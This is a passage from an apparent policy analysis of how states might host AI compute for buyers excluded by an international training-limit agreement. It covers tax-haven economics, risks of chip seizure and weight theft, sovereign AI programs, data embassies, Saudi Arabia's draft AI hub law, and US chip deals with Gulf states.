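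The host state probably couldn't collect most of the money, because the chip owner can seek offers from several governments before the chips arrive. If a second state would host the same tenant for $100 million a year, the first can charge only slightly more, unless it has better power or can connect the site sooner. Competition would then push the fee toward the smallest amount that compensates a host for the penalties it expects.

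The state would also have trouble knowing what to charge. A government that doesn't ask who the tenants are can't tell which are excluded buyers or what they pay. It could charge every tenant the same fee, but raising $740 million that way would take about $2,100 per chip, and ordinary tenants would go elsewhere. It could charge only excluded buyers, but then it would have to identify them and could no longer claim not to have known. A share in the company that owns the chips would solve part of this problem, because the state would receive some of the premium without setting a separate price for it, but the share would also make the state's involvement easier to prove.

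The state could demand more money once the site is running, because moving 350,000 chips to another country would take months, and each idle month would cost their owner about $770 million in revenue. Malaysia has raised charges on ordinary data centers after companies had built them. Changes to its utility rates increased data centers' electricity costs by an estimated 5 to 15 percent, and water tariffs rose by 30 to 50 percent in the main hubs. The same percentage increase in electricity costs at the site in this example would bring in $37 million to $110 million a year.

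A chip owner who expects the government to renegotiate will try to protect itself before signing. It could insist on a fixed price for power, start with a small site, or pay the fee monthly and withhold enough money to make a broken promise expensive for the host. Foreign courts are unlikely to enforce a government's promise to ignore a treaty, so the chip owner would want a discount for relying on that promise. A buyer that needs the chips for only 100 days could simply finish the work and leave before the government can renegotiate.

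## Why small states undercut others, and why buyers prefer well-governed hosts

Most economic theory about states undercutting one another concerns taxes, where the undercutting states are usually small. The theory explains how a small state can profit from a low tax rate that would lose a large state money. It applies only partly to compute, because a limit on training raises no revenue for the government that imposes it, and because the harm from breaking the limit could also reach the host.

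### A small country's gain from a lower fee

Kanbur and Keen (1993), in *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, modelled two countries of different sizes that each set a tax to raise as much revenue as possible. They were thinking of shoppers who cross a border to pay less sales tax. Agrawal (2023), in *Limits to Competition*, builds on their model and notes that it applies to anything taxable that can move at some cost, including profits and capital.

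Suppose a large country has 100 AI companies and a small one has 10. Each company needs one data center, and each government charges an annual fee for every data center on its soil. A company moves abroad if the fee it saves is more than the cost of moving, which varies evenly across companies from zero to $30 million a year. If *c* is the highest moving cost and *s* is the small country's number of companies divided by the large country's, the revenue-maximizing fees are

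*small country's fee = c(1 + 2s)/3*

*large country's fee = c(2 + s)/3*

With *c* at $30 million and *s* at 0.1, the small country charges $12 million and the large one $21 million. The $9 million difference draws 30 of the large country's 100 companies to the small one. By charging less than $21 million, the small country gives up $90 million from its own 10 companies but collects $360 million from the 30 arrivals. The large country could win its companies back by cutting its fee to $12 million, but it would then collect $1.2 billion from all 100, less than the $1.47 billion it already gets from the 70 that stay.

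| Arrangement | Small country's fee | Large country's fee | Companies that move | Small country's revenue | Large country's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sets its own fee | $12m | $21m | 30 | $480m | $1,470m |
| Agreed minimum of $15m | $15m | $22.5m | 25 | $525m | $1,688m |
| Both charge $15m | $15m | $15m | 0 | $150m | $1,500m |
| Both charge $21m | $21m | $21m | 0 | $210m | $2,100m |

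The table shows two results that Kanbur and Keen proved in general. The small country loses from a common rate anywhere between the two original rates, but both countries gain from a minimum rate in that range. The minimum helps the small country because the large one responds by raising its own fee, so the small country can charge more and still be much cheaper. A difference in size also makes competition more damaging. If the same 110 companies were split evenly, each country would charge $30 million and collect $1.65 billion.

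A state with no AI companies of its own has no domestic revenue to lose, so in this model it would charge $10 million and attract 33 companies. If moving cost half as much, both fees would halve. Moving compute costs little before construction and a lot afterward, so states will compete hardest for companies that haven't built yet.

A large country has less reason to loosen a limit on training than to cut a tax, because its treasury loses no fee when a barred developer leaves. Companies that want to stay and compete may still press it to loosen the limit. The result about minimums probably carries over better to training limits. A small state could support a weak worldwide standard that lets it be more permissive than others, while opposing one that makes every country equally strict.

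Agrawal extends the model to three jurisdictions and finds that total revenue is higher when a group agrees on its own common rate than under a minimum rate. But without side payments, two jurisdictions will voluntarily join such a group only if they are fairly similar in size. By that reasoning, a large coalition can't expect a very small state to give up its advantage without compensation.

### Havens that sell evasion

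In the example above, companies relocate, but many tax havens instead help companies avoid tax on income they earn elsewhere. Slemrod and Wilson (2009), in *Tax competition with parasitic tax havens*, treat these havens as draining revenue from other countries, which then spend resources trying to limit the loss. They find that the smaller countries choose to become havens and that closing some or all of the havens would make the non-haven countries better off.

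Suppose a company owes $10 million in tax at home and pays a haven $2 million to help hide its income. The home government loses the $10 million and might spend another $3 million on audits, for a total of $13 million. The haven's income is always smaller than the home government's loss, because the company wouldn't pay more than it saves.

A compute haven would be more like a tax haven than a cheap place to shop. Its customers might send abroad only the training run that is forbidden at home. Other states would lose the protection the limit was meant to provide and have to spend more on inspectors, satellite images and tracking chips. They might be able to pay a haven more to stop than it earns from its customers, although the payment could attract imitators. Closing only some havens could also make the rest more profitable, as Elsayyad and Konrad (2010) argue.

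### The harm that falls on others

A host collects the whole fee but bears only part of the harm from an unsafe AI system. It gains money from hosting if

*F > k × H*

where *F* is the fee, *H* is the expected harm to the whole world and *k* is the host's share of that harm. Suppose a forbidden training run has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, spread across countries in proportion to their economies. The expected harm is $10 billion. A state with 0.01 percent of the world economy would bear $1 million of this, so a fee of $100 million would look very attractive. A state with a quarter of the world economy would bear $2.5 billion and refuse. At this fee, any state with less than 1 percent of the world economy would gain.

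The real share could be even smaller because an AI system that helps criminals attack banks, for example, would do most of its damage where the large banks are. A small state has about as little reason to care about such harms as a tax haven has to care about another country's budget.

The objection is that a catastrophe would also harm the host. A tax haven doesn't lose revenue when another country's tax base shrinks, but if an AI system killed everyone, the host's citizens would die too, so each citizen of a small state would face the same risk as each citizen of a large one.

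A small state can accept a lower fee because it divides the money among fewer people. Suppose hosting adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies, and the government values each citizen's life at $2 million. The expected loss is $200 per citizen. A fee of $100 million is worth $250 per citizen in a state of 400,000 people, so the government would accept it. In a state of 4 million, the same fee is worth $25 per citizen, so the government would refuse. The lowest acceptable fee is $80 million for the first state and $800 million for the second. A territory of 16,000 people would accept as little as $3.2 million.

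A small state would therefore still accept a lower price than a large one when the harm would affect everyone, but that price is no longer close to zero, and it rises quickly with the perceived danger. If the added risk were 1 in 100, the state with 400,000 people would need $8 billion, much more than the $740 million to $3 billion a year that premiums of 8 to 33 percent would bring in at a 1 GW site. A government that took such a risk seriously would have no financial reason to host the run.

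I doubt this would stop every government. Some won't believe the risk is that high, and officials who personally receive the money may not weigh it against their citizens' lives at all. A government may also think another state will take the tenant if it refuses. If it puts the chance of that at 90 percent, it would expect refusing to prevent only a tenth of the risk, so the lowest fee it would accept also falls to a tenth. Several states could each reason this way and together create a danger that none of them would have accepted alone.

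### Tax havens are mostly well-governed

These models suggest there should be far more havens than there are, since many small, poor states need revenue. *Which countries become tax havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009) finds that about 15 percent of countries are tax havens and that almost none of these are badly governed.

They started with an existing list of 41 tax havens and found governance scores for 33 of them and for 176 other countries and territories. Each score averages up to five World Bank measures: political stability, government effectiveness, the rule of law, control of corruption, and "voice and accountability", which covers elections and civil liberties. They left out a sixth measure, regulatory quality, because some of its underlying surveys ask about taxes. The scores run from about −2.5 to 2.5, with a world average of zero. Tax havens averaged 0.73 and other countries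 −0.13.

Havens are also richer than other countries, and rich countries tend to be well governed. The paper's statistical model therefore accounts for income, population, region, UN membership, access to the sea and distance from major financial centers. For a typical country with fewer than a million people, raising its governance score from Brazil's level (about 0) to Portugal's (about 1) increases the chance of being a tax haven from 26 percent to about 61 percent.

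That effect is large but imprecise. The sample includes only 56 small countries and territories, and the result is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. Within one standard error of the estimate, the second figure ranges from 40 to 78 percent. The evidence is stronger in the full sample of 208, where the link between governance and haven status is significant at the 5 percent level and remains when the researchers exclude African countries or the poorest ones.

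Dharmapala and Hines think low taxes attract investors only to countries that can credibly promise not to take the investment later. They tested this on what American companies owned in 55 countries in 2005. Among the better-governed half, a tax rate one percentage point lower went with about 6 percent more American investment. Among the rest, the tax rate made no measurable difference. A badly governed state that cut its taxes would probably lose revenue and get little investment in return.

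It is less certain that good governance causes countries to become havens. Countries rarely become havens or stop being havens, so the researchers couldn't compare them before and after. Becoming a haven could itself improve governance by bringing in money and foreign lawyers. Efficient bureaucracy in the early 1980s predicts haven status in 2004, which suggests good government came first, but that test covers only 66 countries, including few havens. The list of havens may also miss badly governed states that offered low taxes and attracted nobody.

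Voice and accountability is the only one of the five governance measures with no significant link to haven status. Investors seem to care more about courts and officials than about elections, so a monarchy with reliable courts could still attract them. Tax havens also have few natural resources. They average about $100 per person in oil, gas, coal and metals underground, compared with $2,737 in other countries, although the data cover only 14 havens. A typical tax haven would therefore have the courts for a large data center but lack the power, while many energy exporters would have enough power but lack the courts.

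### What a chip owner has to fear

A data center's assets are much easier to seize than a bank account held through a haven. The $19 billion of chips in a 1 GW site would sit in the host's territory, where its police could take them. If the owner estimates a 1 percent chance of seizure each year, the expected loss in the first year is $190 million. An annual chance of about 4 percent would cancel out the savings from free electricity.

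Future income from the site might not be enough to deter the host from seizing the chips. In the middle case of the earlier calculation, the state's take is $207 million a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that income is worth about $2.1 billion even if it lasts forever. Seizing the chips would bring in more than twice as much if the state could sell them for a quarter of their price. The state would have some trouble selling them, since chips need spare parts and software updates from their maker. But excluded buyers would be eager for them, and grey-market dealers rarely ask where chips came from.

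A host that had only this site to lose might therefore seize the chips. Most governments would hold back because they could also lose other foreign investors, access to loans, and assets abroad that a court could freeze. Well-governed states usually have more of these to lose, and their own courts might order them to return the chips. This is probably the best reason to expect an owner to choose such a host even if power there cost much more.

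Theft of model weights, the trained parameters of an AI system, is harder to deter than seizure of the chips. A security service with access to the building might copy the weights without interrupting the tenant's work. The tenant would keep paying and might never find out, so the host wouldn't risk its reputation as it would by taking the chips. Good courts would help little if the owner couldn't prove the theft, or would have to admit to a forbidden training run to bring the case.

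A government can also raise taxes or power prices once the chips are installed, which Dharmapala and Hines count as a form of expropriation. Owners are more likely to lose money this way than through outright seizure, because the host can take a little each year without driving them out.

Good government also has a disadvantage for excluded buyers, because other governments can pressure a state that has reliable courts, rich investors and a reputation to protect. When the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, campaigned against tax havens, 33 jurisdictions outside the group promised more transparency and exchange of information, and only five had not done so by 2004. An excluded buyer needs a host that will keep its promises to the buyer but disregard its promises, or other states' demands, about AI, and there may be few such governments.

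### Renting the chips instead

The customer doesn't have to own anything in the host country. It could put the chips in another company's name or rent them and pay as it goes. In the earlier example of a 100-day training run that cost $173 million, a customer that paid weekly would risk at most about $12 million in prepaid rent. If the host seized the chips, the customer would lose time but could resume elsewhere from a saved copy of the model.

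Whoever owns the chips will charge for the risk of seizure. For a chip that costs $54,400, each percentage point of annual seizure risk adds about 6 cents to the break-even hourly rent. A 10 percent risk adds 62 cents, which is 21 percent of a $3 rent. Ordinary tenants would not pay that much extra when they could rent in a safer country. A buyer who cannot rent there, and is willing to pay a third more, or an extra $1 an hour, could cover an annual risk of 16 percent.

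Poor governance therefore raises the price of compute but doesn't necessarily rule a country out. A badly governed host might attract only buyers who are excluded elsewhere, which might make its business more like money laundering than tax avoidance. Dharmapala and Hines cite a study that found no link between the quality of a country's government and whether the OECD had accused it of facilitating money laundering.

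For a renter, weight theft may be a more expensive risk than seizure. If the finished model is worth $600 million and there is a 10 percent chance of a theft that halves its value, the expected loss is $30 million. That is $1.25 per chip-hour over the 24 million chip-hours of the same run, twice the cost of a 10 percent seizure risk. A developer can ignore the risk of theft if it plans to publish its weights or uses the site only to run models that are already public.

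A customer can hide its involvement by putting the chips in someone else's name, but this weakens its claim to them. If the nominal owner sells the chips or goes bankrupt, the customer may have to reveal the arrangement to get anything back. Even a customer that only rents chips can have billions at stake, as Apex may have had through the deposit listed in Megaspeed's records.

A state with a large sovereign fund could remove the fear of seizure by owning the chips itself and renting them out. Customers would then worry mainly about theft and interruption.

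### What else small states sell

Small states already earn money from rights that only a government can grant. Anguilla, a British territory of 16,000 people in the Caribbean, controls internet addresses that end in .ai. It earned EC$230 million (US$85.3 million) from them in 2025, according to Anguilla Focus' *ai revenue on course to surpass 2025 after half-year total hits EC$196.8m* (2026). That is about $5,300 per resident. The next table compares this with other such businesses and with the middle case for a 1 GW data center.

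| State and product | Income a year | Share of government revenue | Capital needed | How fast customers can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anguilla, .ai addresses | $85m | About 40% | Almost none | When the address comes up for renewal |
| Liberia, ship registration | About $20m | 2–3% | Almost none | Weeks |
| Dominica, citizenship | Over $100m in good years | Perhaps half | Little | They pay in advance |
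| Bhutan, bitcoin mining | About $100m of sales in 2023 | Over 10% that year | About $500m | No outside customers needed |
| Paraguay, power for cryptocurrency miners | $39m per 100 MW | Under 1% | Power lines; miners bring machines | Months |
| 1 GW AI data center | $207m | Depends on the state | $26bn | Months for chips; the building stays |

The figures for Liberia, Dominica and Bhutan are rounded approximations and could be off by a third or more. Paraguay's figure is revenue before costs and assumes a price of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The capital in the last row consists of $19 billion for chips and $7 billion for buildings.

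Government of Anguilla's *2026 Estimates of Recurrent Revenue, Expenditure & Capital* (2026) puts the government's total expected revenue for 2025, excluding capital receipts, at EC$560 million, which is also about $207 million. A gigawatt of compute would bring in about two and a half times as much as .ai, but someone would have to invest $26 billion first. Anguilla didn't have to build anything comparable for .ai. An American company, Identity Digital, runs the registry for a small percentage of the sales.

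Events elsewhere increased Anguilla's income from .ai domain names and could also reduce it. The island earned EC$87 million in 2023 and EC$104 million in 2024, and its 2025 total exceeded even the government's forecast for 2027, according to Anguilla Focus' *ai domain surge brings EC$230m windfall to Anguilla in 2025*. In September 2026, Donald Trump ordered that artificial intelligence be called "super intelligence". Portfolio's *Nagy csapás érte a „.ai” domainnevet tulajdonló szigetet?* (2026) reported that applications for Slovenia's .si addresses rose from 2,000 in August to 44,000 in September, although Anguilla's technology minister said demand for .ai had not fallen.

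Other small states earn less than Anguilla from their internet domains. Tuvalu gets about 9 percent of its government revenue from .tv, and Montenegro's .me has brought in nearly $128 million since 2007, or less than $7 million a year, according to *Small countries, super domains* (Fitzpatrick, 2026). These states happened to be assigned marketable country codes. More states have spare electricity than have such codes, so a compute host would face more competitors than Anguilla does.

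Liberia is an exception to the rule that buyers prefer well-governed hosts. It built one of the world's largest ship registers and kept it through a civil war, with a company in the United States handling most of the administration. A shipowner can fly the Liberian flag without ever sending the ship to Liberia, so the government has nothing to seize. Dharmapala and Hines leave Liberia out of their main analysis, partly because the war badly damaged the quality of its government long after it became a tax haven. Its register suggests that buyers will accept a weak state as long as their property is somewhere else, which isn't possible with an AI data center because the hardware sits in the host country.

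Citizenship programs depend heavily on other governments. Buyers value Caribbean passports partly because they allow visa-free travel to Europe, which gives the European Union a strong bargaining position. After the European Union set a deadline of June 2028, Dominica agreed to stop taking applications in February 2029 and close its program on 1 January 2030, according to Times Caribbean's *DOMINICA TO END CBI PROGRAMME IN 2030* (2026). Antigua and Barbuda has proposed closing its program by December 2030. Writeups 24's *Antigua and Barbuda proposes ending Citizenship by Investment Programme by 2030* (2026) reported that the country's prime minister asked for European money to help replace the income, which had contributed to a 2025 budget surplus, before interest payments, of almost 5 percent of GDP. He also warned that an earlier end would hurt developers and banks with existing commitments.

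Cryptocurrency mining is the closest comparison to AI compute, since it also turns spare electricity into income with machines that soon become obsolete. Bhutan's state holding company owns mining machines and runs them when the rivers are high and hydropower is plentiful. It doesn't have to win a foreign tenant's trust, but it bears the risk of falling bitcoin prices. Paraguay mostly sells power to private miners, and it raised their tariff in 2024, after many had installed their machines. Miners can tolerate such an increase better than an AI company can, because their machines are cheaper and work independently, so they can relocate one container at a time. They also have no model weights that could be stolen.

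A state can start selling addresses or ship registrations with just a law and a contract. But a 1 GW data center takes two years or more to build. During that time the state earns almost nothing, the tenant has already put money into construction, and other governments have time to decide how to respond.

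## Hosting for control rather than income: sovereign AI programs and data embassies

Some governments would host compute even at a loss because they want AI systems and the chips that run them under their own control, an aim that governments and companies call sovereign AI. A state that pursues it may build data centers that no tenant has asked for, and may object to foreign inspectors for reasons unrelated to excluded buyers.

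### What a government gets for its money

The usual argument is security of supply. A country that rents all its compute abroad could lose it in a trade dispute or a war. Suppose a state fund owns the chips in a 100 MW site and can rent them out for only $2 an hour. By the earlier calculation, it loses about $170 million a year. The loss is worth bearing if

*L < p × q × D*

where *L* is the annual loss, *p* is the chance each year of being cut off from foreign compute, *D* is the damage this would cause and *q* is the chance that the local site keeps working when it happens. If *D* is $5 billion and the site is certain to keep working, the fund is a sensible purchase once *p* exceeds 3.4 percent. If the site has only a one in four chance of working, *p* has to be almost 14 percent. A site that depends on foreign staff, software and spare parts may stop just when the government needs it.

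A government can also buy much less of this insurance. A 10 MW site would lose about $17 million a year and still hold around 3,500 chips. Singapore does something similar: it runs more than 70 percent of its eligible government systems on commercial clouds, but it also gave its national supercomputing center S$270 million in 2024 for a new machine, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain & Company.

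Local-language models are another common reason, since foreign companies may neglect a small language. Training one takes little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training needs 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text needs 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 1,000 H100s would finish in about five days and draw less than 2 MW. The run would also stay below the 10^24 FLOP limit in their draft agreement, though it would need the inspectors' approval. Serving the model to millions of people takes more chips, but a local-language model alone can't justify a gigawatt of computing capacity.

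Bargaining power and prestige are harder to price. Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia offers AI companies compute, investment and access to its market as a package. Compute may therefore help the country win things it wants more than rent, such as research offices or a say in how a company serves the region. The Saudi cabinet named 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence, and the country plans the world's largest government data center, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi designates 2026 as Year of Artificial Intelligence*. A government gets most of the prestige from the announcement, even if nobody uses the chips later.

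Compute is a weak hedge against falling oil income unless the state owns the chips. The Saudi government received roughly $200 billion from oil in 2024. In the earlier middle case of $207 million a year per gigawatt, replacing a tenth of that would take 97 GW of data centers, almost twice the country's average power use. A state fund that owned the chips and rented them out at $3 an hour each would need about 14 GW. At $5 an hour it would need less than 3 GW, but a government that relied on this income would be exposed to chip rental prices instead of oil prices.

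Saudi Arabia's announced projects are much smaller. At $3 an hour, Humain's two projects, with a combined 84 MW, would earn their owner about $120 million a year above a normal return, or 0.06 percent of the country's oil income. They make more sense as a way to gain experience and win further chip approvals.

### Brazil

Brazil has similar aims but no oil fund as large as those in the Gulf to pay for them. The northeastern state of Piauí leads SoberanIA (from the Portuguese for "sovereignty"), a project to develop a language model in Brazilian Portuguese. By the calculation above, a project like this needs hundreds or thousands of chips, which a state government could rent.

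Brazil's federal government has tried to attract private data centers through REDATA, a tax incentive program that President Lula created by decree in September 2025. It suspended several federal taxes on data-center equipment. In return, companies had to use clean energy, offer at least 10 percent of their capacity to the domestic market and invest 2 percent of the value of the equipment in Brazilian research and development. The decree was temporary and needed Congress's approval by late February 2026, so its terms suggest what Brazil wanted, but investors may no longer be able to claim the incentives.

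At a 100 MW site with 35,000 Blackwell chips, the 10 percent would be 3,500 chips, more than enough for the language model in the example. The 2 percent would be about $38 million on $1.9 billion of hardware. Brazil could therefore secure local capacity without buying any chips, though Brazilian customers would still pay rent and the treasury would give up the taxes. But these terms don't specify who runs the site.

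### Who operates the data centers

A government may have less control over a data center on its soil than it expects. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, a study led by a researcher at the US think tank RAND, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) recorded who operates 775 existing and planned data-center projects outside the United States. The projects are in 123 countries and have a total value of $360 billion. To find them, the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, and used ordinary searches where it found nothing clear. They then read the news articles, government announcements and industry reports themselves and recorded 26 facts about each project.

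| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

US companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for about half of the investment, because they run the largest sites. If the projects with no known operator follow the same pattern as the rest, the US share of investment is about 75 percent. Richardson and colleagues put the share of all foreign operators at 53 percent, but this seems to count Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Excluding those companies lowers the figure to about 49 percent.

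The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf projects, and China's data centers are badly underreported. Investment is only a rough measure of computing power. The study's US operators include Equinix, which mostly rents out space and so knows little about its tenants' work.

These shares matter because the government hosting a data center and the operator's home government can both claim authority over the same machines. Both the United States and China have laws that can force their companies to hand over data stored abroad. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US government may have a legal claim over about 76 percent of the world's compute, counting the 54 percent located in the United States and the foreign sites run by US companies. They caution that actual control depends on whether the company cooperates and what the host government does.

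In practice, the host could send police to the building, while the operator's government could order the company to shut out a customer. A host that wants a secure supply should therefore assume a low *q* if its operator is American and it fears a dispute with the United States. An American operator is even worse for a host that wants excluded buyers as customers. Such a host would need a domestic operator or one from a third country, and third-country companies ran almost none of the AI investment in the study.

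Going without a foreign operator isn't easy. About 12 percent of all the projects, and 30 percent of those in Malaysia, reported serious setbacks such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers. Shortages of money, power, skilled staff and chips were among the most common causes, though the study doesn't test whether domestic operators do worse. Every AI project that disclosed its chips used American designs, so even a fully domestic operator would remain exposed to US export controls.

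### Data embassies

In a data embassy, a host state lets another state's law govern data or machines on its soil. The guest gets capacity abroad without giving up legal control. Estonia made the first such agreement, with Luxembourg, in 2017, after large cyberattacks ten years earlier showed how much the country depended on its computers. Estonia keeps copies of government data and essential registers there so that the state can keep working if its own systems fail. Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

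Bahrain uses a domestic law instead of a treaty. It allows foreign law to apply to approved cloud facilities, so data there can remain under Swiss law, for example. This legal protection does not defend against physical attack, as the 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers showed.

Backup copies of registers probably fit in a few racks. Newer proposals also cover computing, which makes them relevant to AI. At a World Economic Forum session in Davos in January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister said that shortages of water and energy limit what countries can build at home, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* explains that hosts hope for investment, more demand for their cloud industry and closer ties with the guest.

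The World Economic Forum paper offers governments a framework for negotiating these agreements. Most of it is about reassuring the guest. It recommends that guests be allowed to encrypt their data without giving anyone else the keys, and that agreements strictly define and log every host request for access. But it also recommends independent audits, AI safety evaluations suited to the work, and regular oversight, perhaps by a joint commission that reviews technical data from the site. It warns that weak or incomplete laws can create loopholes that others exploit. The paper doesn't discuss limits on training, so it gives no guidance on what such a commission should do if it finds a forbidden training run.

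### Saudi Arabia's draft law

The most detailed proposal is Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law. The country's communications regulator published it for comment on 14 April 2025 and closed the consultation a month later. It doesn't appear to have become law. The law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists it as not enacted, and the World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May 2026. If the government adopts it, it will take effect 60 days after publication in the official gazette, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*.

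Articles 3 and 4 of Saudi Arabia's draft AI hub law cover private hubs, which a foreign government would use exclusively and run under its own law. A bilateral agreement would set immunities for the hub's "staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. Saudi authorities could enter only in case of fire or a national emergency, according to *KSA*, a commentary on the draft by the lawyer O'Connell. Those exceptions wouldn't admit an inspector who merely suspects a large training run. The host could still meter the hub's electricity from outside, which would reveal the size of the cluster but not its use.

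Articles 5 and 6 cover extended hubs, the most likely form for a commercial AI cluster. A company would operate the hub under a foreign state's law, and that state's government would have to guarantee that the company obeys the rules. Lawyers describe the immunities differently. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) says the provisions for private hubs also apply to extended hubs unless the parties agree otherwise, while Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* calls the privileges "limited". The bilateral agreement would presumably settle which immunities apply.

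Articles 7 and 8 cover virtual hubs, in which a Saudi-approved cloud provider hosts foreign customers. The courts and authorities of a customer's home country would have exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's content, including software and data. The provider would have to keep compliance records. Saudi Arabia could still act if it "reasonably considers" that the hosting or processing could harm the kingdom or any other state. This is the draft's broadest power to intervene, but Saudi authorities wouldn't have to use it, and they might have trouble spotting harm in content they have no routine right to examine.

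Under Article 9, the Council of Ministers could end any arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest broke down. The hub would then keep its legal protection for a period so that customers could move their data. Pinsent Masons gives this period as at least 120 days for hubs in general. Al Tamimi & Company applies the 120 days only to virtual hubs and says the bilateral agreement sets the period for the others. With 120 days of protection, a 100-day training run could start on the day of the termination notice and finish in time, unless the notice also stopped new work.

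### Reassurance or a gap in inspection

These immunities may simply be a way to reassure lawful customers. A European hospital, for example, may be unwilling to put patient records in a country whose government could read them. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects the draft to let EU rules on data and AI apply inside a Saudi hub. If the guest state belongs to an agreement on training limits, its own regulators could inspect the cluster, which might improve enforcement if the host has few AI experts.

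But if the guest hasn't joined the agreement, it has no limit to enforce, and the host has promised not to look inside. A developer could then carry out a run that the agreement forbids but that is legal under the only law that applies to it, even though neither government set out to attract excluded buyers. In a virtual hub, the developer might need only a subsidiary incorporated in a permissive country. This resembles ship registration, where owners choose which country's rules apply by choosing where to register, except that Saudi Arabia would have to approve the provider first.

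The first reading fits the available evidence better. When the regulator wrote the draft, there was no treaty on AI training to evade, and Saudi Arabia joined an AI partnership hosted by the OECD in 2026. The country also needs American chips, which come with conditions that no Saudi law can waive. But the draft's wording allows both outcomes, and the bilateral agreements that would fill in the details don't yet exist. The outcome would depend on six kinds of clause in those agreements.

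| Clause | What the Saudi draft provides | What would keep the cluster open to inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a guest | A state with a bilateral agreement; for virtual hubs, the customer's home state | Only states that enforce the agreed limits |
| What the immunity covers | In private hubs, the premises and technology as well as the data | Data and model weights, but not chip counts or power use |
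| Who may enter | In private hubs, Saudi authorities in an emergency | Named inspectors, at short notice |
| Records | Compliance records in virtual hubs | Each customer's identity and compute use, in every hub |
| Power to intervene | Optional, if processing in a virtual hub could harm any state | A duty to stop runs above the limit |
| After termination | Protection continues while customers move | Customers may remove data but not start or continue training |

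The right column is a suggestion and doesn't come from the draft. The clauses on guests and entry matter most, because a host that accepts only members of the agreement, or admits the agreement's inspectors, can safely be generous in the other clauses.

Such terms need not expose the guest's secrets, since the billing records and basic technical data that Heim and colleagues describe don't show what went into a model. A hospital or bank would lose almost nothing by accepting that much monitoring. A foreign defense ministry might still refuse, so a refusal wouldn't prove that a guest was hiding something forbidden. The host could reduce this problem by capping the size of any hub it exempts. A cap of 16 H100s, the threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would allow a backup of government registers but not a useful training cluster.

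## What the Gulf states received for accepting security conditions

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have the energy and capital for large AI sites, but they can't import the best chips without American consent. Between May 2025 and November 2026 they obtained it in exchange for promises of investment in the United States, security rules for their data centers and, in the Emirati case, help in a war. These agreements are the best available evidence of what it takes to keep an energy-rich state from serving buyers that another government wants to exclude.

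### The May 2025 accord with the UAE

The Biden administration required a license for advanced AI chips bound for the Gulf, partly because it feared they would end up in China. Just before Donald Trump visited the region in May 2025, his administration scrapped a newer, stricter system but kept the license requirement. On 15 May, the United States and the UAE signed an agreement in Abu Dhabi to build a 5 GW AI campus there, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*.

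The United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, the Emirati AI company. At 350,000 Blackwell chips per gigawatt, those would fill 1.4 GW a year and the whole campus in about three and a half years. The UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, but The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reported that the UAE had not divided the sum into specific projects.

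The two sides are supposed to match each other's investments dollar for dollar, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, but it is unclear which spending counts. If the UAE had to match the full cost of a 5 GW campus at Bernstein's figure of $47.3 billion per gigawatt, it would have to invest about $237 billion, or a sixth of its pledge. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* puts the cost of the campus at more than $30 billion, which probably excludes the chips. Matching $30 billion would take about 2 percent of the pledge.

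The UAE would own whatever it bought with the pledged money, so the pledge costs it only the return it could have earned elsewhere. The UAE already had large holdings in the United States and may have planned much of this investment anyway, so the cost could be close to zero. But a slightly lower return on even a small part of the money could outweigh the profit on the chips. At a rent of $3 per chip-hour, G42 would earn about $400 million a year above a normal return on 100,000 chips. The UAE would lose the same amount if it moved 3 percent of the pledged money into US investments that paid one percentage point less.

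### The licenses of October and November 2025

The first licenses, in October, covered only American companies with data centers in the UAE. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had to satisfy "very strict conditions" to get one, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. Further licenses would depend partly on how the Emirati investments developed.

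On 19 November the US government approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met what the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* calls "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Press reports valued 35,000 chips at about $1 billion, but the chips and their share of the servers would cost $1.9 billion at the price Datasection paid in Japan.

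Saudi Arabia's crown prince was in Washington that week and raised his country's investment pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion, as Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) reported. On the day of the approval, Humain announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, though it had permission for about 6 percent of them.

Deliveries were even slower than approvals. Just Security reports that only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 by July 2026, and that officials released chips only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges.

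### The rule of July 2026

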